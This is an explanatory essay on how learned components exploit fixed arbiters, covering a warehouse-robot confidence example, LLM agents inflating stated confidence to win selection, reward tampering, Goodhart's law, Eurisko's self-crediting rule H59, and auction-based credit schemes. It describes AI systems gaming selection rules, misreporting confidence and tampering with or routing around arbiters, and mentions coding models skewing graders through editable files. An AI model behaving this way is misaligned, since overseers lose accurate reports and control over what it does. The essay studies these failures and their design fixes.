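# Learned components that exploit a hardwired arbiter, in AI systems and in addiction

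## What a hardwired arbiter is and how learned parts can get past it

Many learning systems consist of several learned parts and an arbiter, which is a single fixed mechanism that determines which part acts or gets the credit. Engineers write arbiters into programs that choose among trained controllers, and some neuroscientists describe parts of the brain in similar terms. A fixed arbiter is appealing because training cannot rewrite it. But training can still shape all of its inputs, so a learned part can gain control or collect credit without doing the job the arbiter was meant to reward.

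### A robot with three policies

Suppose a warehouse robot has three policies, which are learned mappings from sensor readings to motor commands. One was trained in open aisles, one in crowded aisles and one on the loading dock. At every moment, each policy outputs an action and its confidence, between 0 and 1, that the action will succeed. A line of code that training doesn't change gives control of the motors to the policy with the highest confidence.

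In a crowded aisle, the crowded-aisle policy succeeds 80% of the time, the dock policy 50%, and the open-aisle policy 40%. As long as the reports match those rates, the rule picks the right policy.

Suppose training strengthens whatever a policy did when it won the motors, and outputs vary from trial to trial. The open-aisle policy usually reports about 0.40 and loses, so training doesn't strengthen that report. On a rare trial it reports 0.85 and wins, and training makes high reports more likely. The crowded-aisle policy has been winning at 0.80, so training keeps it there until it starts to lose. Then its occasional higher reports are the ones that win, and training raises its number too.

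| | True success rate | Report at the start | Report after some training | Report after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-aisle policy | 40% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Crowded-aisle policy | 80% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Dock policy | 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Robot's success rate | | 80% | 40% | 57% |

When every report is 1.00, the rule has to break ties at random, which gives 57%, the average of the three rates. The line of code never changes, but halfway through the robot does worse than 57% because the policy with the most inflated number is also the worst driver.

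That line of code is the arbiter, the mechanism that decides which of several components gets control, credit or reward. It is hardwired, meaning that designers set it (in an animal, the genome would) and the learning it governs does not change it. The policies are learned components, a term that also covers rules, habits and subnetworks whose content comes from training or experience. Moving the motors is called control, and choosing which policy moves them is called meta-control.

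An arbiter decides which component is in control now, while a reward signal is a number that changes how a component behaves later. The robot could have both, with the confidence rule choosing which policy controls the motors and a separate bonus for every parcel that arrives undamaged. If all three policies shared that bonus, an inflated report from the open-aisle policy would reduce its bonus by causing fewer parcels to arrive undamaged, and training would push the report back down. If only the policy in control received the bonus, inflating the report would still benefit it, since 40% of a bonus is better than none. In the example, selection itself served as the reward, so one mechanism did both jobs. A reward function also does both jobs in a system with a single network, because it determines which of many competing habits training strengthens and so, over time, which ones control the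 system.

### Language models under the same rule

Builders of multi-agent systems, in which several language models propose answers and a coordinator selects some of them, use rules much like the robot's. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 200 web-search queries, each with room for two agents' results. They froze every agent's result and initial confidence, then asked the same model to report its confidence again under different payoffs. When the payoff depended on selection alone, reported confidence was on average 0.218 higher than when the model was asked again neutrally, and 95.8% of eligible agents crossed the selection cutoff. The agents had no training in between and were responding to a payoff they could read, so the change was quicker than the robot's drift and arguably closer to deliberate exaggeration. *The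 Confidence Game* (2026) models delegation to an AI agent as a repeated signalling game and similarly concludes that the agent can have an incentive to distort its confidence.

To reduce inflation, Zhou and colleagues also rewarded accuracy with a Brier score, which penalizes the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome. Inflation dropped to 0.070, but 51.6% of eligible agents still crossed the cutoff. Overstating a belief by d lowers the expected score by d², while crossing the cutoff brings a fixed benefit. An agent whose belief is 0.1 below the cutoff loses 0.01 by overstating it enough to cross, and gains a place that might be worth 0.05. Weighting accuracy more heavily narrows the range of beliefs for which exaggeration is worthwhile but never eliminates it.

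Subtracting the benefit of selection from the agent's payoff worked much better. When agents had a tool that calculated what each possible report would earn, the crossing rate fell from 75.3% under accuracy scoring to 2.1% under this compensation. A more elaborate scheme, which also subtracts what the other agents lose when an agent is selected, lowered it to 0.8%. Both schemes require designers to know what selection is worth to the agent. When that estimate was off by 5%, the elaborate scheme produced the same allocation as undistorted reports only 46.5% of the time, and simple compensation did so about 15% of the time.

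A confidence rule can also choose badly when nothing has exploited it. Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing*, audited a protocol in which the most confident agent speaks next. On 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems, agents running OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b stated 79% confidence on average and were right 52% of the time. With these agents, the rule found a correct answer in 49.7% of decisions, about the same as the 49.0% for a random pick among the valid answers. With Google's gemma-4-31B-it, it found one in 36.2%, against 47.4% for the random pick. The audit involved no training to win turns, so stated confidence was a poor measure here rather than one corrupted by training. Jiang and colleagues could rescale the scores until stated confidence matched accuracy almost exactly, but that kind of rescaling cannot correct the order of two wrongly ranked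 answers, and the rule chooses only by rank.

### Hijacking, routing around and tampering

The robot's open-aisle policy hijacks the arbiter. A learned part hijacks an arbiter when it gets selected by corrupting or gaming the arbiter's inputs, while the arbiter works as built. Here the arbiter compares the three numbers correctly on every trial, but the numbers no longer carry information about driving.

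A learned part routes around the arbiter when it produces behaviour by a path the arbiter does not govern. Suppose every policy can reserve floor space on the warehouse robots' shared map, even when it does not control the motors. The open-aisle policy could reserve space until only its preferred path is free, and so determine where the robot goes while the crowded-aisle policy nominally drives. The arbiter's rule would not prevent this, because it takes confidence as input, not the map. Omohundro (2008) describes a more ambitious version, in which an AI system with a built-in aversion to programming its own machine code hires an outside agency to do what it wants, or builds an interpreted layer on top of the machine code and programs that. He thinks there are endless ways around an internal restriction unless its designers formulate it extremely carefully.

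Tampering changes the arbiter itself. If the robot's actions can change the memory that stores the rule, a policy might trigger an update that replaces "highest number wins" with a rule that always selects that policy. This can happen even to a hardwired arbiter, because "hardwired" means only that the training procedure can't alter it. The robot might still alter it by other means, such as using an arm to reach the circuit board.

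Researchers who study reward draw the boundaries a little differently. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) distinguish changing an agent's reward function from corrupting the information that the function receives about the world. They count both as reward tampering but exclude gaming, where the agent collects unintended reward from a process it has not interfered with. If a policy holds a cardboard box in front of the camera so that every aisle looks empty and its confidence goes up, Everitt and colleagues would call that tampering. By the definition above it is hijacking, because the rule has not changed.

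The right repair depends on the route a learned part takes past the arbiter. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats gaming as solvable in principle by improving the reward model, the learned part that scores behaviour. But a better reward model does not help against an agent that bypasses or alters it. Likewise, a better confidence measure for the robot would help against inflated reports but would do nothing about the shared map.

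### Why none of this needs intention

The open-aisle policy's high reports became more common because training strengthened the reports that won. The policy isn't scheming, though the words "hijack" and "game" suggest it is, and it need not represent the rule at all.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, begin with Hanoi in 1902, where French officials paid a bounty for rat tails and residents bred rats to collect it. John and colleagues argue that such exploitation need not be deliberate. In their account, a pressure towards failure arises when feedback based on a measure has consequences for the parts being regulated, and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the measure without serving the goal. Whether the parts search on purpose or vary at random, they eventually find an easier way to raise the measure,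 and feedback amplifies it. The robot meets both conditions, since winning has consequences and a policy can raise its number without driving better. John and colleagues add that the pressure does not guarantee failure, because other constraints on the system can hold it back.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, describes AI training in similar terms. In its account, a pattern of cognition is selected when it gains influence over what the AI does, and it gains that influence through the behaviour it causes. Biology shows that selection can miss the fittest even when nothing is trying to cheat it. *Selection of the fittest or selection of the luckiest* (2025) models evolving populations in which selection acts on how well an organism does, which depends partly on its genes and partly on chance. In the model, moderate restrictions on reproduction reliably preserve the fittest genotypes,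 but more intense selection favours lucky organisms.

### Proxies, pressure and Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity that an arbiter uses in place of what its designer wants. In the warehouse, the designer wants an intact parcel, and the proxy is the confidence report. Optimization pressure is how hard a process searches for whatever scores well. Researchers measure it in training steps, samples, or distance from the starting policy.

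Goodhart's law connects the two. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* pairs this with Strathern's later, better-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

Optimizing a proxy for a goal often improves results at first and then harms them. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) trained a language model on its own self-certainty, roughly how far its predictions for the next token (a word or piece of a word) depart from an even spread over the whole vocabulary. Directly increasing this number raised accuracy at first, but then the model collapsed. A milder method, which used certainty only as a relative weight in training, stayed stable in the same comparison. Training on certainty is still risky,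 and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) describes runs on two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, in which certainty rose while accuracy on a mathematics test fell to zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that a cautious trial may miss this problem because a proxy can track the goal over the ordinary range and fail only at the extremes that strong optimization reaches.

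The law describes a tendency, and exceptions are easy to construct. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth supposes that value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, that limited resources impose 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and that an optimizer maximizes only x because beauty is hard to measure. The optimizer ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, for a total value of about 4.25. If it starts at x = y = 3, value falls from 6 to 4.25, but if it starts at x = y = 2, value rises from 4 to 4.25. That final value is still well below the best feasible value of about 6.64, reached at x = y ≈ 3.32.

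The effect of optimizing a proxy also depends on how its error is distributed. The proxy can be treated as the goal plus an error, and optimization as keeping only the highest proxy scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies the outcomes by what happens to the goal, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) relates them to how common extreme values are. Where extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, top scorers tend to be good and optimization remains useful. As extreme errors become relatively more common, further optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful. In the warehouse, training can freely change the reports but doesn't change driving skill, so the top report differs from the others mostly in its error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a geometric argument to reach a compatible conclusion, that more optimization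 makes the failure more likely and that a proxy reward closer to the true one suffers less from it.

### Prediction error

In many learning systems, how much a component changes after a win depends on how unexpected the win was. Prediction error, written δ, is the reward received or newly expected minus the reward predicted. If the prediction stands at 0.6 and a reward of 1 arrives, then

δ = 1 − 0.6 = +0.4

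and a learner that corrects a tenth of its error each time moves its prediction to 0.64. Over repeated trials the prediction approaches 1, δ shrinks towards 0 and learning stops. An ordinary reward, in other words, cancels its own teaching signal once the system predicts it. If the reward then fails to arrive, δ is about −1 and the prediction falls. News counts as well: a cue that lifts the expected reward from 0.2 to 0.7 gives a δ of +0.5 before anything has been delivered.

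If the robot's policies learn this way, one lucky win explains the open-aisle policy's rise. The policy had predicted almost no chance of winning, so the win produced a δ close to 1. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, research on this kind of learning found that the responses of some dopamine neurons are much like δ. Addictive drugs act on that same dopamine system.

### Should the arbiter learn?

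Designers disagree about whether the arbiter should be hardwired. A hardwired "highest number wins" rule stays the same even after the open-aisle policy wins ten thousand times, so learning cannot corrupt it. But learning also cannot improve the rule when the reports become unreliable or the warehouse changes, and John and colleagues point out that any proxy reflects only a finite set of environments. A learned arbiter could compare each policy's reports with its record of collisions and start to discount that 0.85. However, it would then depend on data that the policies help to produce, so a policy could capture it by driving well during the arbiter's training and carelessly afterwards. Those who favour fixed parts can cite AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes's picture of the brain, in which a mostly hardwired subsystem steers a large learning one. Their opponents can cite Rich Sutton's 2019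 "bitter lesson", which Asterisk summarizes as the success of simple general methods, given enough computing power and data, over hand-crafted details.

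## Eurisko's rule that credited itself with other rules' discoveries

Eurisko, a discovery program that the Stanford computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, started with an arbiter that its learned parts could rewrite. One of the rules it generated credited itself with other rules' discoveries, and its value rating rose almost to the maximum. Lenat responded by hardwiring a small part of the program so that the rules could not change it.

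### How Eurisko chose what to do

Lenat's previous program, AM, explored mathematics by combining and modifying concepts from set theory. Several hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb, told it which ideas to pursue. AM arrived at arithmetic and prime numbers, but the journalist Johnson (1984) reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the share of its new concepts that were good then fell from 62.5% to less than 10%. Its heuristics suited sets and did not change as its concepts did. Lenat wanted Eurisko to revise its heuristics as well as its concepts.

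Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes a program that stored every concept as a unit, a record with named slots. The unit for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had one slot for the damage the gun did and another, MyCreator, for the person or heuristic that had made the unit. Its Worth slot held a number from 0 to 1000, which started at 500 and fell to 100 as simulated ships carrying the gun lost to heavily armoured ones. Heuristics were also units, with slots for their conditions, actions and Worth, so one heuristic could edit another just as it could edit the unit for a gun.

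Eurisko ran three nested loops, each of which selected something, executed it and then did a post-mortem. The outer loop selected a topic, such as games or number theory. Each topic had an agenda of proposed tasks, each with a priority and supporting reasons, and the middle loop took the top task after rechecking its reasons. The inner loop selected and ran heuristics that might help with the task. In the post-mortems, Eurisko recorded the time spent and the units created, and decided whether to put an unfinished task back on the agenda.

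When two heuristics were otherwise equal, Eurisko preferred the one with the higher Worth. In *Starting EURISKO* (Lenat, 1981), a log of an early run, a heuristic called H1 gave each task it proposed an agenda priority equal to the average of its own Worth and the Worth of the unit to be worked on. Another heuristic in the log deleted units that kept producing useless concepts once their Worth had dropped to 175 or below. A heuristic with a high Worth was therefore used earlier, got more of the program's attention and was less likely to be deleted.

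### How H59 reached 999

H59 was one of the first heuristics that Eurisko generated, and its Worth soon reached 999. Lenat was excited, but he could not see why it deserved the score. After monitoring it closely, he found that whenever the program made a conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers, so the program credited it for a conjecture that other rules had produced.

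The paper says that the scores reflected factors such as how little computing time a unit had wasted and how many interesting analogies it had led to, but it gives no formula for dividing credit. In *EURISKO*, a letter to Lenat after a talk, Sleeman (1983) asked how the program assigned credit and blame, which he called "clearly critical".

An invented formula shows how a rule can gain control through false credit. Suppose four rules, A, B, C and H59, each start with a Worth of 500, and each valuable conjecture adds 20 points to every rule listed as its discoverer. A, B and C make 25 valuable conjectures between them, while H59 makes none but adds its name to every list. Another heuristic, with a Worth of 700, then proposes building new variants of each rule and sets the priorities by averaging, as H1 did.

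| | Conjectures made | Conjectures credited | Worth | Priority of building variants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | 10 | 10 | 700 | 700 |
| Rule B | 8 | 8 | 660 | 680 |
| Rule C | 7 | 7 | 640 | 670 |
| H59 | 0 | 25 | 1000 | 850 |

Eurisko would work on variants of H59 first. Some of those variants would probably keep the code that signs conjectures, so they would start to gain points too. A, B and C would keep their points in this example but fall behind in the queue, while the program spent its time on variants of a rule that has discovered nothing.

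H59 hijacked the arbiter: it left the calculation of Worth alone and falsified the records that went into it.

Such a rule could arise without being designed. In the 1981 log, heuristics wrote a "CreditTo" tag on each task they proposed, and the code that wrote the tag was part of the heuristic and could be edited. Eurisko made new heuristics by changing a randomly chosen slot of an old one. One such change produced a variant of H1 that gave the credit for its tasks to a different rule, H1-2. Another produced a variant with a Worth of 291, compared with 705 for the original. Random changes were thus already altering both the scores and which rules received credit, and a change that happened to favour the rule containing it would tend to last.

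### What the protected code changed

A log of which rule was running when each conjecture appeared would have allowed a check to remove any discoverer the log did not support. But in Eurisko, the log and the check would have been as editable as everything else. A mutation that deleted the check, or exempted one rule from it, would have raised that rule's Worth, and the program would have kept the mutation for the same reason it kept H59. The rules could also have edited a second check added to guard the first.

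Lenat found this kind of exploitation "particularly difficult" to prevent because rules with full access to the program's code would also have access to any safeguard in it. He does not describe a rule that disabled one. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. The paper mentions this code in only one sentence and does not cover what it did or whether rules like H59 came back.

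Protecting code against edits does not make the credit records true. Suppose the protected meta-level contains the function that gives a rule 20 points for each conjecture that lists it as a discoverer. If rules can still write to the list of discoverers, H59 can add its name and raise its score to 1000 exactly as before. To stop H59, the protection has to cover the list too. Protected code would enter the name of the rule that was running when the conjecture appeared, and no other code could add a name later.

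Even an accurate list can be exploited. Lenat mentions that many of Eurisko's "new" concepts turned out to be equivalent to ones it already had. A rule that restated a valuable conjecture in a different form would have created the restatement, so it would collect credit unless the program recognized the duplicate. Credit is also hard to divide when rules work together. Tasks in the 1981 log often credit two heuristics, for example H1 for proposing a change and H3 for randomly picking the slot to change. An accurate record of which rules took part doesn't show how much each contributed. Auction-based systems try to solve this problem by making rules transfer credit to one another. Coding models today can similarly distort the score from a grader they cannot edit if the grader relies on files they can edit.

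### The program's attempts to change its own control

Protecting the arbiter also prevents the program from improving it, and Lenat had made the control loop editable so that the program could improve it. *Overview of EURISKO* (Greiner, 1981) said that essentially everything in the program was explicit and easy to modify. Users were then making almost all the significant changes, but Greiner, who worked on the project, expected Eurisko to start improving itself soon. Two years later Lenat reported that the program's changes to its own control code had "always resulted in bugs". He blamed its inadequate knowledge of programming and of how learning works.

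The editable loop was useful in other ways. Eurisko could explain to a user what it was doing and why, detect that it was probably stuck in an infinite loop, and find heuristics whose quick relevance test had become slower than the full test meant to follow it. To do these things, the program had to be able to read its control structure but didn't need permission to rewrite it.

The bugs are weaker evidence for hardwired control than they look, because Eurisko's mutations did badly on almost any large piece of code. In early versions, the code in a heuristic's slots averaged about 60 lines, and changing it almost always made the rule worse. After Lenat divided the code among many more specialized slots, averaging about 3 lines, a high proportion of changes gave useful rules. When Eurisko edited parts of its own program by replacing one equality test with a faster, stricter one, most of the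 substitutions caused errors and a few were improvements. A program with better ways of editing code might have managed its control loop better.

Eurisko did catch some bad rules without help. One mutation replaced AND with OR in the test for whether a heuristic called H12 was potentially relevant to a task. The new version passed this test much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original, and the program detected the mismatch and deleted the new version. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and kept one against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. It could catch the error because it had a separate record of true relevance to compare with the test results. Nothing comparable seems to have checked whether H59 deserved credit as a discoverer, since H59 had altered the list that should have exposed it.

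On another occasion, during what Lenat calls a "daring but ill-advised experiment", Eurisko created a heuristic for eliminating all machine-made heuristics. The damage was limited only by luck, because the new heuristic was itself machine-made and Eurisko happened to choose it as one of the first to delete. If Eurisko had gone through 100 machine-made rules in random order, it would have deleted about 50 of them, on average, before reaching this one. Protecting the arbiter's code would not have helped, because the rule used the ordinary power to delete units.

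### How far to trust the story

The evidence for H59 is one anecdote from Lenat, the program's author. He gives no count of how often such rules appeared and no comparison of runs with and without the protected code. Johnson, who interviewed him, tells what is probably the same story with different details. In Johnson's version, the rule searches the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and puts its own name in their MyCreator slots. He says the rule did nothing useful, but he mentions no repair.

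Stories about Eurisko have changed in the retelling. Kenyon reproduces Richard Forsyth's account of Eurisko's rule for deleting machine-made rules. In that account, Eurisko has noticed that human rules tend to be better than its own, and the first rule it deletes is the deletion rule itself. Lenat wrote only that this rule was "one of the first" to be deleted, and he attributed the rule to an experiment.

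Readers can accept the basic mechanism with little trust in Lenat's account, however. If rules can write the credit records and credit raises Worth, a rule that puts its own name on other rules' discoveries will gain Worth until something stops it. The 1981 log shows that credit tags were part of the rules' editable code. But readers have only Lenat's word that the program produced H59 unaided and that protected code was an adequate fix.

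Lenat's own part in the runs makes the first of those claims harder to judge. While Eurisko was designing fleets for a war game called Traveller, he went through its output after every 12 hours or so of machine time, removing heuristics he thought invalid and rewarding those he "understood and liked", so Worth partly reflected his opinions. He also caught H59, which he looked into because its score was so high. He might not have noticed a similar rule that had levelled off at 700.

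The best outside evidence that Eurisko could find loopholes comes from the game Traveller. Its fleets won the national tournament in 1981 and again in 1982, after the organizers had changed the rules to remove the oddities it exploited. Under one rule, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. These tricks served Lenat's purpose, which was to win, whereas H59's trick defeated his purpose. But Lenat credited himself with about 60% of the victory and Eurisko with 40%, and the wins are not enough to confirm what happened inside the program.

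For decades, outsiders could not check the claims made about Eurisko. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame writes of "grand claims but few eyewitnesses" and says that Lenat guarded the source code and later reported having kept no copy. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown concede that discovering new heuristics proved much harder than expected and claim only "some successes".

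In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame found the code among his old Stanford files, which were password-protected while he was alive. A programmer called seveno4 then got Eurisko running with almost no changes and gives instructions for doing the same in *EURISKO*. This shows that a working program existed, and it lets anyone inspect how the rules assigned credit. Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports a run that produced H59. The long Traveller runs took place on Xerox workstations, so the Stanford files may not match the version Lenat describes in 1983. A fair test would record every change to the creator slots over many long runs without Lenat's daily weeding, then repeat the runs with those slots protected.

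## Fixed auction rules among competing learned parts

Eurisko's rule H59 could attach its name to other rules' discoveries because doing so required no payment. In an auction, rules have to pay for the chance to act. The auction is the hardwired arbiter, and the rules that bid are the learned components. Each rule's money is a number stored beside it. The rule pays out of what it earned earlier and recovers the money only if its action turns out to be worth something.

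### Holland's classifier systems

The computer scientist John Holland introduced learning classifier systems in 1976. In the standard version, which Bull, in *Learning Classifier Systems*, describes, each rule has a condition and an action written in the symbols 0, 1 and #. The # is a wildcard, so the condition 1#1 matches both 111 and 101. Rules whose conditions match the current input compete to set the system's next action and to post messages on a shared list, where other rules can respond to them. A rule's bid is

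bid = β × specificity × fitness

where specificity is the share of symbols that are not wildcards, fitness is a running score of the rule's usefulness, and β is a constant well below 1. If β is 0.1, a rule with a specificity of 2/3 and a fitness of 90 bids 6. The system then picks winners at random, with better odds for higher bids.

Holland called the scheme for distributing bids and rewards the bucket brigade. The winners' bids go into a bucket, and the winners from the previous step share them equally. Any reward from outside goes to the rule that produced the last output. That rule's fitness rises, so it bids more next time, which raises the fitness of the rules that acted just before it. Over many trials, rules that acted much earlier also gain fitness from the reward. A genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the fittest ones, so an error in assigning fitness affects which rules exist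 as well as which ones act.

Classifier systems had some early successes. In 1983 David Goldberg trained one with 60 rules to control a simulated gas pipeline, and it became effective after about 1,000 simulated days. Holland most wanted classifier systems to chain rules together to solve interesting problems, but *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that they never managed to, and attributes the failure to the payments.

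### How a rule could earn without contributing

The equal split makes free-riding possible. Suppose two rules post messages at the same step, one useful and one irrelevant. The next winner responds to the useful message and pays 6 into the bucket, so each of the two rules receives 3. If the irrelevant rule has a specificity of 1/3 and a fitness of 30, it bid only 1 for its place, so it gains 2. Its fitness keeps rising as long as it appears beside useful rules, until it levels off at 90, where its bid equals the 3 it receives. By then it has the same fitness as the rule that bid 6, and the genetic algorithm is copying it.

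Baum and Durdanovic make a similar argument about the outside reward. They say that many rules are active at once in a Holland system, so no rule has a clear claim to the reward, and the active rules usually share it. A rule can then profit by being active when the reward arrives, even if its action makes the system worse. They present this as a consequence of the design, citing Baum's earlier work, and don't show a logged example of a rule doing it. Bull's version would prevent this because only the last rule to act gets the outside reward, but it would still split the bucket equally.

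Stewart Wilson's simplified classifier system of 1994 gave rules fewer ways to earn undeserved reward. It dropped the message list, rewarded only the rules that had proposed the action the system took, and reduced the strength of matching rules that had proposed something else. A rule could no longer earn reward for an irrelevant message, but it could still earn reward by proposing the same action as better rules.

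### Conservation of credit and the Hayek machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed an earlier repair. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) credits his work of 1987 and 1989 with letting agents set their own bids and requiring conservation of credit, so that whatever one agent pays, another receives. Without conservation, agents can earn from the payments themselves. If a payment of 5 arrived as 6, two agents could repeatedly buy control from each other, together gaining 1 at every exchange without ever working on the task.

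Conservation does not stop the free rider in the last example, however. The bucket took in 6 and paid out 6, but half of it went to a rule that had done nothing to earn it. To prevent that, the system has to specify who owns what.

Eric Baum added ownership in the Hayek machine, a population of small programs that each have their own wealth. At every step, each program simulates its actions and computes an estimate of the resulting state's value. It bids that estimate or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, carries out its actions, and receives any reward from the world plus the next winner's bid. In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested, a program that becomes rich enough creates mutated copies of itself, and the system deletes any program whose wealth falls below its starting capital.

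Baum and Durdanovic state three conditions:

- Some agent owns everything. The Hayek machine auctions the whole world to one agent at a time, and only that agent can act on it, sell it or collect reward from it.
- Transactions between agents are voluntary. The current owner can refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself.
- Transactions between agents conserve money.

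If these conditions hold and agents make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the total that the world pays the system. Agents that make losing trades go broke. In his first paper on the machine, *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum wrote that an agent can enter if and only if its expected utility is greater than that of its direct competitors.

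### The same harmful rule under two payment schemes

Suppose a task pays 10 if the system solves it. The current state gives a 70% chance of success, so it is worth 7. A badly calibrated rule bids 7, wins, and takes an action that cuts the chance to 20%. The state is now worth 2, and the next bidder pays 2 for it.

Under Baum's auction rules, the harmful rule has paid 7 and received 2, so it loses 5. If it had only its starting capital, the system deletes it at once. If control were free and every rule active in a rewarded episode got an equal share, the harmful rule's expected share with three other rules active would be a quarter of 2, or 0.5.

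| | Baum's rules | Free control, shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rule pays | 7.00 | 0.00 |
| Harmful rule receives, on average | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Harmful rule's gain or loss | −5.00 | +0.50 |
| Effect on the other rules combined | 0.00 | −5.50 |
| Effect on the whole system's expected reward | −5.00 | −5.00 |

The damage to the system is the same in both columns. Under Baum's payments, the rule that caused the damage bears all of it, whereas under sharing that rule makes a small profit and the others bear the loss.

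The first column holds only if the next bidder prices the spoiled state correctly. If that bidder pays 9 for a state worth 2, the harmful rule profits by 2 and the bidder takes the loss. The bidder will eventually go broke, but the harmful rule may have multiplied by then.

The scheme also depends on the external reward matching the intended goal. Baum's conditions direct every agent towards extracting that reward, so if it is a poor proxy, the surviving agents will be good at exploiting it together. This hardly mattered in his experiments, because a program could check exactly whether a puzzle was solved.

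### Blocks World, with and without the conditions

The main test was Blocks World, a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The machine moves blocks among the last three stacks, one at a time from the top, until the second stack matches the first, and then declares that it has finished. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (Baum, 1999) reports that the machine learned to solve Blocks World problems of any size efficiently when given simple features and extra rewards for partial progress.

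Baum and Durdanovic removed the extra rewards in a later version, Hayek3, and paid only for a finished stack, but they gave the programs a function that counted how many blocks were already correct. Within a few hundred thousand practice problems, Hayek3 was solving almost all problems with 100-block templates, and its best run solved nearly 90% of those with 200 blocks in three colours. A conventional neural-network learner with the same counting function reached eight blocks on an easier form of the task. Without the counting function, Hayek3 still solved templates of about 50 blocks.

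The programs had divided the work into three roles. A few, which Baum and Durdanovic call cleaners, removed wrong blocks. About a thousand stackers tried different ways of adding correct ones, and closers declared the puzzle finished. Hundreds of programs might act in sequence before any reward arrived, so the early ones survived only because later ones paid them.

Baum and Durdanovic then broke their own conditions:

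- When they broke conservation so that agents could create money, the system learned to exploit every such opening instead of solving the puzzles.
- When money leaked out too fast, through a tax on computing time, the economy collapsed into what were essentially random agents.
- When they chose the winner at random in proportion to its bid, as Wilson had proposed, the system never solved a problem with more than six blocks, even with the counting function. An owner in this version cannot reliably keep control by outbidding others, which violates property rights.

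The first result comes closest in this work to a documented case of learned rules prospering without contributing, and the creation of money was responsible. Baum and Durdanovic give this result one sentence and don't describe what the exploiting programs did or how quickly they took over, so the evidence is weaker than it could be. Only the third result includes a number. Baum drew a sweeping conclusion from this work in a later book, which Somers (2010) quotes in *Compuchemical Economies*: "an evolutionary program will always discover any loophole to earn money more simply."

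Another drawback of the fixed payments was that a chain of agents lasted only if each was followed, on average, by one that bid more, since otherwise the earlier agents lost money. A human programmer would naturally give urgent rules high bids so that they act first, but many programs written that way would go bankrupt in the Hayek machine even though they solve the problem. Baum and Durdanovic say this is why the first version could handle large puzzles only with rewards for partial progress.

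### Why a second-price auction makes honesty pay

In the Hayek machine, the winner pays its own bid. An agent that values control at 7 and bids 7 gains nothing by winning, so it does better to bid just above its strongest rival. If that rival bids 4, the agent can win with 4.1. Bidding well therefore requires predicting the other bids, and the winning bid no longer measures how much the winner values control.

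The economist William Vickrey analysed a different rule in 1961, under which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose again that control is worth 7 to an agent, and consider what happens if it bids something else:

- If it bids 10, the result changes only when the best rival bid is between 7 and 10. Against a rival bid of 9, it now wins and pays 9 for something worth 7, losing 2.
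- If it bids 5, the result changes only when the best rival bid is between 5 and 7. Against a rival bid of 6, it now loses an auction in which it would have gained 1.

The component's own bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. Bidding 7 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. This payment rule removes the incentive that led the warehouse robot's policies to inflate their confidence reports, since a policy that overstated its value would sometimes have to pay more than control was worth to it.

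The argument assumes that the agent knows what control is worth to it, that this value does not depend on the other bids, that the agent can pay, and that its current bid does not affect later auctions. It also assumes no collusion. If two agents value control at 7 and 6, no one else bids, and both bid honestly, the first wins and pays 6. If the second agrees to bid 0, the first pays nothing, and the two can split the 6 they saved. In a chain of auctions, that 6 would have gone to the previous winner, so the agent that set up a valuable state gets no credit for it.

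### Vickrey auctions inside a learning system

Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) put this auction inside a learning system in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*. They knew of no proof that the bidding schemes of Holland, Schmidhuber and Baum led a whole system to its best behaviour, and set out to design a scheme that would. Each agent has one fixed operation, such as "move right", and a bidding policy. The winning agent performs its operation, which produces the next state to be auctioned.

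The first theorem assumes that each agent already knows the long-run reward the system would get if that agent acted now and the system acted optimally afterwards. If every agent values control at that amount, each agent's dominant strategy is to bid honestly, and the auction always selects the best action.

But agents do not start with that knowledge. Chang and colleagues therefore defined an agent's value for control as the immediate reward plus the next winning bid, slightly discounted for delay. Values then depend on what others bid, which breaks one of Vickrey's assumptions and weakens the guarantee. Honest bidding is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by changing its bid while the others stay honest. This result does not cover cases where several agents change their bids together or where the agents never reach honest bidding.

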